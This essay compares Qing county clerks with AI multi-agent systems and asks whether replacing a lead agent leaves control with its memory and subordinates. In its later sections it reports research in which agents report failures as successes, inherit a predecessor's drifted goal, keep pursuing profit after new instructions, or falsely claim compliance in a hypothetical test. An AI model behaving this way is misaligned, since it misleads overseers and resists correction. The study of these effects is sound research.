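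Sichuan's deed tax is better evidence that pay mattered more than length of service. After the provincial bureau took over the tax in 1908, its deputies collected fees for themselves, as the magistrates had done. The deputies were new men in a new office, so they had not needed years in the post to learn how, though they may have relied on the old clerks for information.

Revolution broke out in October 1911, when the new salaries had been in force for only a few months in most places. Like the Yongzheng emperor's reform, the plan tested only what happened when the state paid officials better without changing how their staff made a living.

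### Forty-one men in Ba County

The court also tried to weaken clerks and runners by reducing their numbers. It relied on magistrates to cut their own staff, and its ability to make them obey varied. Campbell and Gao compared magistrates' careers in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries with records of disasters and harvests. A plague of locusts, which the rules treated as a sign of negligence, made a magistrate more likely to leave office. So did famine, but floods, droughts and epidemics did not. They conclude that the state enforced these rules until about 1880 but not afterwards.

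Beijing could find out about locusts or a famine without asking the yamen's clerks, but it had no such way of knowing how many runners a county employed. Punishing magistrates for disasters may also have helped the staff a little, since every dismissal brought in a new magistrate who did not know the county.

When the Empress Dowager Cixi ordered the cuts of 1901, the rules on disasters had apparently been ignored for two decades. In Ba County, the magistrate Zhang Duo answered her order with the two different reports that Yan and Cao found in the archive.

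The formal report listed 41 lawful posts: 13 head clerks, 8 tax runners, 6 police runners and 14 guards. Zhang added that the offices of his subordinate officials had barely enough staff and could hardly lose any. The 1910 census counted almost a million people in the county, so if the formal report had been true, each of the 41 men would have served about 24,000 residents.

In the private note to the prefect, Zhang explained why the official numbers were false and gave the real ones. He had 229 clerks and 649 extra runners in the tax and police squads. He asked to keep 100 clerks and 400 runners:

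229 − 100 = 129 clerks to go

649 − 400 = 249 runners to go

That would have been a cut of 43 percent. But Zhang also asked for permission to keep hiring helpers whenever he was short of men, so someone who lost his place on the list could have come back as a casual helper, doing the same work and living on the same fees.

These figures still leave out the lawful posts, several other squads and the subordinate officials' staff. Yan and Cao add them and reach a total of about 1,500. Most worked in shifts, so at most about 750 were on duty on any one day, or one for every 1,300 residents. The county covered more than three thousand square kilometres and the staff had no telephones or motor transport, so Zhang's superiors could hardly have expected him to run it with 41 men.

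Ba County had a much larger cut in the 1820s, if Liu Heng's figure of 7,000 runners can be believed. Yan and Cao think he greatly exaggerated, because 7,000 would have been 5.4 percent of the county's adult men. If Liu did cut the irregular runners to 100, their number had grown again by 1901, when Zhang had 649.

Liu left in 1827, and his successors had their own reasons to take people on. Rotation may have undone his work, since no later magistrate had to keep his promises. But the county's recorded population more than doubled between 1824 and 1910, so even Liu would probably have needed more runners if he had stayed. A shortage of lawful posts would explain the case at least as well as magistrates leaving too soon.

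Zhang was more honest in his private note than in his formal report, but the yamen had edited the note too. In the surviving draft, somebody wrote beside an entry for five gatekeepers that these men should be listed under another squad, because the county could not list anyone as a gatekeeper.

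## Does replacing the lead AI agent leave control with its memory, tools and subordinate agents?

When a better or cheaper AI model comes out, developers often put it in charge of an existing system, much as a new magistrate took over an office he had not set up. Unlike the Qing court, a developer can copy the whole system, change one part and run the same work again to test which part determined the result.

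### The parts of an AI system

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as answer questions. The model reads its instructions and a record of the work so far, then outputs a request for an action, such as a web search or a change to a file. An ordinary computer program, called the harness, carries out the action, adds the result to the record and passes the updated record back to the model. The harness also determines which tools the model can use and which old notes it receives. Without those notes, most models would start each session from nothing, because they do not change as they work.

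Larger jobs may need several agents. In the arrangement that *AdaptOrch* (2026) describes, a lead agent splits up the task, assigns the parts to subordinate agents, monitors progress and reconciles the results they report back. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, built a simple version with one subordinate to search the web, one to run code and one to read files. The subordinates could not communicate with each other. All the agents wrote to a shared memory, but only the lead read it.

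A memory store keeps such records outside the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes this memory as entries that an agent can look up and revise one at a time. An entry might be a full transcript, a summary, or a rule such as "check the stock before ordering".

A lead agent has some of a magistrate's problems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes its title from economics, where a principal-agent problem arises when someone delegates work to people who know more about it. A subordinate agent works from local information, and the lead sees only what the subordinate returns. If a subordinate reports that it found no cheaper supplier, the lead cannot tell from the report how thoroughly the subordinate searched.

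### What stays when the lead model goes

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) describes a system designed to survive this kind of replacement. The part that persists consists of an identity (a name, relationships and values), a memory that includes unfinished work, and a "body" of code, prompts, tools and policies. The body would presumably also include the instructions for any subordinate agents. The developer can replace the model, the harness, the computer they run on and the chat accounts through which people reach the system.

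Zhao and Zhao call the persistent part the agent and treat the model as something that runs it. By that definition, the yamen would have been the official, with the magistrate as a part it used for a few years. The definition doesn't settle who has control. They accept that the model and harness strongly determine what the system can do at any given moment, but their design shows how much a successor can inherit.

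A handover has six steps:

1. The old system stops taking new work, and the design locks it out.
2. It saves a checkpoint of its identity, memory and unfinished tasks.
3. The new system checks that the checkpoint is complete and that it can run it.
4. The operator connects the new model, tools and accounts.
5. The new system loads the checkpoint.
6. After a final check, it resumes the same tasks.

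In one live test, Zhao and Zhao moved an established agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which changed both the model and the harness. The agent's identity, memory and body stayed the same, as did the reference numbers of 22 earlier tasks. In another test, tasks went from Codex to a system called Muse and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt, under an operator's supervision. However, the tasks were simple sums, and Zhao and Zhao did not test whether the new model behaved like the old one.

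The design also has something like a magistrate's seal, a number that rises with each handover and marks which copy of the system may act. The software rejects work that carries an older number. Anyone can duplicate the notes, but as Zhao and Zhao put it, "copying memory does not copy authority". People outside the system release the passwords, approve changes to the identity and decide which copy takes over, unless they delegate these decisions. However, a stray copy with working passwords could still act on outside services that do not check the number.

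### The case that control stays behind

Suppose a company has used an AI system to buy supplies for a year, and the developer replaces its lead agent. The new lead reads in the notes that one supplier is reliable and another often delivers late, but it saw none of those deliveries. It asks a subordinate for quotes, and the subordinate still follows the old lead's instructions to try the "reliable" supplier first. The new lead approves the best quote it receives. It formally makes every decision, but the notes and the subordinate have already narrowed most of them to one option.

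The new lead could question all this, but only if something prompted it to. It knows the past year only from the notes and the market only from the quotes. Ch'ü describes a magistrate in a similar position, who had to follow precedents that his clerks had filed.

The software around a model, called its harness, can change what the model achieves. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from tests that kept the same model and changed only the harness. In one comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with one harness and 34 percent with another, so the model alone did not determine the outcome.

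### The case that control goes with the lead

A clerk used his position to earn a living and help his family, which could give him a reason to mislead the magistrate. A file of notes has no such motives, and the developer can read all of it, copy it before trying a change, or erase it. The developer can also replace every subordinate agent along with the lead, whereas a magistrate who dismissed all his clerks could not have collected the land tax.

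Memory is harder to read and erase when it is not text. *RPMem* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns past sessions into a block of numbers, which a decoder converts into small adjustments to the model's parameters. To replace the model, the developer trains a new decoder and keeps the memory. Nobody can look through such a memory for a mistaken entry as they could with a page of notes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* makes the related point that experience stored in a model's parameters is much harder to trace to its source or delete.

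Several experiments also suggest that the lead matters more than its subordinates. Żywot and colleagues varied the size of each separately on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files and other tools. Their smaller lead had 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, it scored about the same whatever subordinates it had:

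| Size of subordinates | Lead with reasoning | Lead without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 23.0% | 7.9% |
| 8 billion | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| 32 billion | 23.6% | 13.3% |

Without reasoning, the lead did much worse and depended more on its subordinates, as an inexperienced magistrate presumably did. *OptAgent* (2026), a study of AI for running buildings, tested 25 pairings of lead and specialist agents and also found that accuracy depended mainly on the lead. *AOrchestra* (2026) started with Gemini 3 Flash as both lead and subordinate. When it replaced only the lead with the weaker Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 80.00 to 56.97 percent.

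These results are less relevant to inheritance than they look, because the subordinates had not spent a year under another lead and the memory was new. The experiments also measured how many tasks the system got right, which may not reveal an inherited preference. A strong lead might answer more questions correctly and still favor its predecessor's preferred supplier, because choosing either supplier would count as correct.

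The evidence on harnesses is mixed too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 coding tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32 percent of the variation in success, differences between models 2.7 percent, and differences between harnesses only 0.3 percent. This result is hard to reconcile with a score that halves when the harness changes, but the size of the effect depends on which models and harnesses researchers compare. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports scores from 33.6 to 53.6 percent across harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent for the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. Stronger models may need less help from the software around them, although the paper compares fewer harnesses for the newer models.

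### The clerks' four premises

The argument that clerks governed the county is sound only if the staff outlast their superior, are the only ones with the information he needs, carry out all his orders and have interests of their own. AI systems meet these conditions to varying degrees.

The memory, tools and subordinate agents outlast the lead agent whenever the developer decides to keep them. Zhao and colleagues write that companies routinely replace the models in working systems, so this must happen often. But the developer can choose which of these to keep, while the Qing court had no second set of clerks to replace those in Ba County.

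The remaining memory, tools and subordinate agents are the new lead's only source of information unless the developer has saved it elsewhere. A new lead with access to the original invoices can check a note about a late delivery against them. If the old lead summarized the invoices and the system then deleted them, the new lead is in much the same position as a magistrate who has only the village clerk's private register.

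A lead agent may be able to do the work itself, without subordinates. Żywot and colleagues also let their smaller lead, with reasoning on, use the tools directly. On GAIA it scored 21.8 percent this way, only slightly below the 23.0 percent it scored through subordinates. On problems from a mathematics competition, however, it scored 40.0 percent alone and 55.0 percent with subordinates. A magistrate who tried to serve every summons himself would have lost far more than this lead did by working alone.

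The comparison is weakest on whether what remains after the lead agent is replaced has interests of its own. A notes file has none. A subordinate agent is more likely to have them, because it is a trained model and might have aims that its developer did not intend, but a developer can remove it without having to find another family willing to do the job. Notes can still pass on someone else's aims. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) found that a successor with no harmful aims of its own can act on those an earlier agent left in memory.

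The argument about clerks fits an AI system best when the developer has kept the old subordinate agents, discarded the original records and given the new lead no tools of its own. Even then, it would need evidence that the subordinate agents have different goals from the lead.

### How much a successor can learn from old notes

*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) tests how well one model can use another's records. Goyal and Ray wrote 48 artificial histories of an agent's work and asked 160 questions about each. Some questions were about a single fact, and others were about facts that had changed, contradicted each other or needed several steps to connect. The answers were random codes, so a model could not have learned them in training and a computer could mark them exactly.

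The two models were small ones with freely available weights, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Goyal and Ray stored each history in four ways:

- **The full transcript**, which the model read from beginning to end.
- **Chunks of the transcript**, from which a search program picked out a few for each question.
- **Notes**, in which a model summarized the history in its own words.
- **Fixed-schema records**, in which a model filled in set fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date.

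A model had to write the notes and the fixed-schema records, so only these two formats could depend on who the writer was. Each model answered questions from its own records and from the other's. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Format | Llama, own records | Llama, Qwen's records | Qwen, own records | Qwen, Llama's records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | 37.62 | 47.53 | 47.19 | 33.91 |
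| Fixed-schema records | 84.56 | 84.45 | 98.78 | 98.80 |

Llama gained 9.91 points when it inherited Qwen's notes, while Qwen lost 13.28 points when it inherited Llama's. This seems to be mainly because Qwen took better notes. In a preliminary check, its notes kept 85.6 percent of the evidence needed to answer the questions, compared with 64.5 percent for Llama's. Goyal and Ray attribute about 80 percent of the notes' total shortfall to information lost during the writing. Rewriting the notes in the new model's style did not help.

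The fixed-schema records barely changed in value when they changed hands. But Goyal and Ray had designed the fields around the events in their histories, so a real office would find it harder to choose fields in advance. The nearest Qing equivalents would be the penal code and the standard report forms, which a private secretary could use in any yamen.

Before collecting their main results, Goyal and Ray wrote down four predictions, each of an effect larger than five points. The two that failed were that notes would lose value after a change of model, and that they would lose more than fixed-schema records. Both tests averaged the two directions of change, so Llama's gain cancelled out Qwen's loss. The estimates were −1.47 and −1.51 points, small effects of the opposite sign to those predicted. The large differences in the table are real, but they support a narrower claim, that inherited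 notes can help or harm depending on which model wrote them and which model reads them.

One successful prediction was about search. The system converts each chunk of stored text into a list of numbers and looks for lists similar to the question's. Goyal and Ray upgraded the program that makes these lists. Accuracy rose by 11.90 points when they reconverted the whole store, but by only 4.96 when they reconverted half. The half-converted store produced no error message, because the old and new lists were the same length. A new lead could therefore miss much of the past even if nothing is wrong with the notes or the lead.

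The other successful prediction was that a model could repair its notes better from the original history than from the notes alone. Goyal and Ray counted a repair as successful if it restored at least 90 percent of the accuracy the new model had with its own notes. Neither model managed this for any of the 48 histories when working only from the inherited notes. With the full history, Qwen succeeded in 34 of 48, at a typical cost of 76 cents. Llama succeeded in none because it reached its output limit before finishing.

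Llama failed with the notes alone, even though it had done better with Qwen's notes than with its own. It would apparently have been better off leaving the notes unchanged. In a separate test, Llama dropped exact codes from 46 percent of the notes it rewrote.

The study measures recall rather than control. Qwen answered fewer questions correctly after inheriting Llama's notes, but the task didn't require it to give orders or make choices, so the results don't show whether the notes would have changed its decisions. The results do bear on the premise about information. A successor can't recover what its predecessor left out of the notes unless it has the original record, and even then it only sometimes can. Keeping that record also means keeping any private information in it, so some developers will have good reason to delete it.

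### Errors that steer without an interest

Wrong information may lead a new lead agent to act wrongly, rather than just leaving it uninformed as missing information would, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how an agent can relearn a mistake after it has been deleted. The agent draws a wrong rule from a few tasks, stores it and follows it in later tasks, and the records of those tasks show it doing so. If a developer deletes the rule but leaves the records, the agent may draw the same wrong rule from them when it next reviews them for lessons.

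Their direct evidence for this cycle is a correlation. Agents tended to do worse when they used certain stored rules, and in most of the settings tested, records made with those rules at hand were more likely to produce further rules of the same kind. Difficult tasks could have caused both the worse performance and the further rules. A better-controlled comparison shows that keeping rules can do harm, whether or not this cycle is the cause. Wang and colleagues had agents keep records of what had happened and either store each new rule or discard it after one task. In a set of simulated household chores, Llama 4 Scout succeeded in 54.7 percent of tasks when it discarded its rules and 26.7 percent when it kept them. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model, the figures were 96.0 and 92.7 percent.

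Other work suggests that agents have trouble noticing wrong entries. According to *KEEPER* (2026), a false claim can survive an agent's repeated rewrites of its memory and mislead its decisions. An entry that was true when written can also become false. *Experience Rot* (2026) finds that agents stop checking a tool after they have used it successfully. If the tool then changes without warning, they report failures as successes, and when the documentation is incomplete they do worse than agents with no experience. One to ten earlier tasks were enough for this to happen. These agents were relying on their own experience, but a successor that inherited the same record might well make the same mistake.

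A record can even change which goal an agent pursues. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while messages from imaginary stakeholders urged them to cut emissions instead. Most of the models, which dated from 2025, ignored the messages, but an older one, GPT-4o-mini, gradually gave in. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after 30 steps and gave them its record. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the same pressure on their own, kept buying the wrong stocks. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests.

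The successors had already shown that they could follow their instructions, which had not changed, so the old record must have made the difference. But a record affects the lead agent's behavior only as long as the lead follows it. When higher officials ruled against Ye Run, the clerk in Changhua, he looked for another way to get his money. A wrong note can't do that, and a developer who finds it can correct it, along with any records that might reintroduce the error.

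### A two-by-two test

A developer could separate the lead agent's influence from that of its memory, tools and subordinate agents by running the same work with every combination of old and new lead and old and new supporting parts. Suppose a company uses an AI system to hire repair firms, and the old system gives a firm called Alder 80 of every 100 jobs (all numbers here are invented). The developer sets up a new system with a different lead model, lets it build its own notes and subordinates from the same earlier jobs, and finds that it gives Alder 20. The developer then swaps the two systems' leads.

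| Lead agent | Memory and subordinates | Result if the remainder decides | Result if the lead decides | Result if the old pattern needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| New | Old | 75 | 25 | 30 |
| Old | New | 25 | 75 | 30 |
| New | New | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If the remainder decides, Alder keeps most of its jobs under the new lead and loses most of them when the old lead has to work with new notes and subordinates. The size of each influence is the average change when only that part changes:

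Remainder: [(80 − 25) + (75 − 20)] ÷ 2 = 55 jobs

Lead: [(80 − 75) + (25 − 20)] ÷ 2 = 5 jobs

If the lead decides, the two figures are swapped. In the last column, the old pattern appears only when the old lead works with the old remainder, and replacing either one breaks most of it. Both figures in that column are 30, but this doesn't mean that the lead and the remainder each account for half of the result. As with Goyal and Ray's two directions, you can't see what happened from the averages alone.

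A fair comparison would require all four runs to start with the same jobs, budget and unfinished work. The developer would also have to repeat the runs, since the same model can make different decisions from one run to the next. The test also treats memory and subordinates as one part, and separating them would take eight combinations instead of four.

Even a clear result in the remainder's favour would show influence, but not necessarily control. Alder may be the best firm, and the old notes may contain good evidence of that. A sensible new lead would then follow the notes, as a sensible magistrate followed a reliable clerk's advice.

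The developer should therefore repeat the test with an order that goes against the old pattern, such as a limit of 40 jobs in 100 for any firm. If Alder drops to 40 under the new lead with either set of notes and subordinates, they shaped the lead's default choice but could not block an order. If Alder gets 40 with the new set but still gets 70 with the old one, while the lead reports that it has complied, the old set's influence would be much closer to the clerks' kind of power. The developer could then give the lead the original invoices and permission to replace a subordinate. If the lead still could not bring the number down, control over that decision would have stayed with the old notes and subordinates.

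### Studies that come close

Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, ran something very like the first part of this test. They gave pairs of models a series of connected tasks in shopping, travel planning or web search, and replaced the model partway through. Each model worked in some runs with its own history and in others with its partner's. They then measured how far the newcomer had moved towards its predecessor's way of working:

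(new model with old history − new model with its own) ÷ (old model with its own − new model with its own)

A score of 0 means the new model kept its own habits, and 1 means it fully adopted its predecessor's. In the invented example, a new lead that gave Alder 75 jobs would score (75 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20), or about 0.92.

Models often took on their predecessors' habits. When shopping with its own history, a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters checked its work and mentioned the budget more often than one with 4 billion. After the larger model inherited the smaller one's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller one. The smaller model also picked up habits from the larger one. In one case, it copied the larger model's more detailed searches and bought the right item, which it had missed with its own history.

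Habits also affected results. The larger model completed 23.7 percent of the remaining tasks after inheriting the smaller one's full history and 29.9 percent after inheriting only a summary, which contained fewer examples of how the smaller model worked. Both scores were lower than with its own history. The smaller model did best with the larger one's full history, completing 28.6 percent, compared with 14.7 percent with a summary. A developer who can choose what to pass on therefore has considerable influence over which habits survive.

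The study is an incomplete test of control. The new model inherited the state of the task, including earlier purchases, along with its history, so the history was not the only difference. The models also had no subordinates.

Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, came closer to separating the record from the work itself. They had a cheap model start on a software problem, then handed it to a stronger one from the same company. Sometimes the successor got the full record and the edited files, and sometimes only the files. These are the percentages of problems solved:

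| Who did the work | Claude models | GPT-5.6 models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7 | 58.7 |
| Strong model alone | 79.2 | 83.7 |
| Strong model with the old record and files | 69.2 | 67.5 |
| Strong model with the old files only | 72.4 | 79.7 |

When the strong model inherited everything, it closed less than half of the gap between the two models. Removing the record helped, especially with the GPT models. The old files presumably account for most of the remaining gap, since the successor had to start from its predecessor's half-finished repairs. For the Claude pair, discarding everything and starting over gave better results and cost less, averaging 90 cents per problem, including the wasted work, compared with $1.61 for continuing. A magistrate who discarded the tax registers and started over could not have done as well.

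When a strong model handed over to a weak one, the record helped. The cheaper Claude model solved 65.6 percent of problems with its predecessor's record and files, and 60.9 percent with the files alone. A strong influence from the parts that were not replaced is therefore not always worth removing.

None of these studies replaces memory and subordinates together, and most do not tell the new lead to depart from the old pattern. The closest to doing so is another experiment by Menon and colleagues, who had a model maximize profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its standing instructions to minimize emissions instead. The model and its history stayed the same. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, as they had in their own records, while the version of Sonnet that reasoned step by step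 usually obeyed the new instructions.
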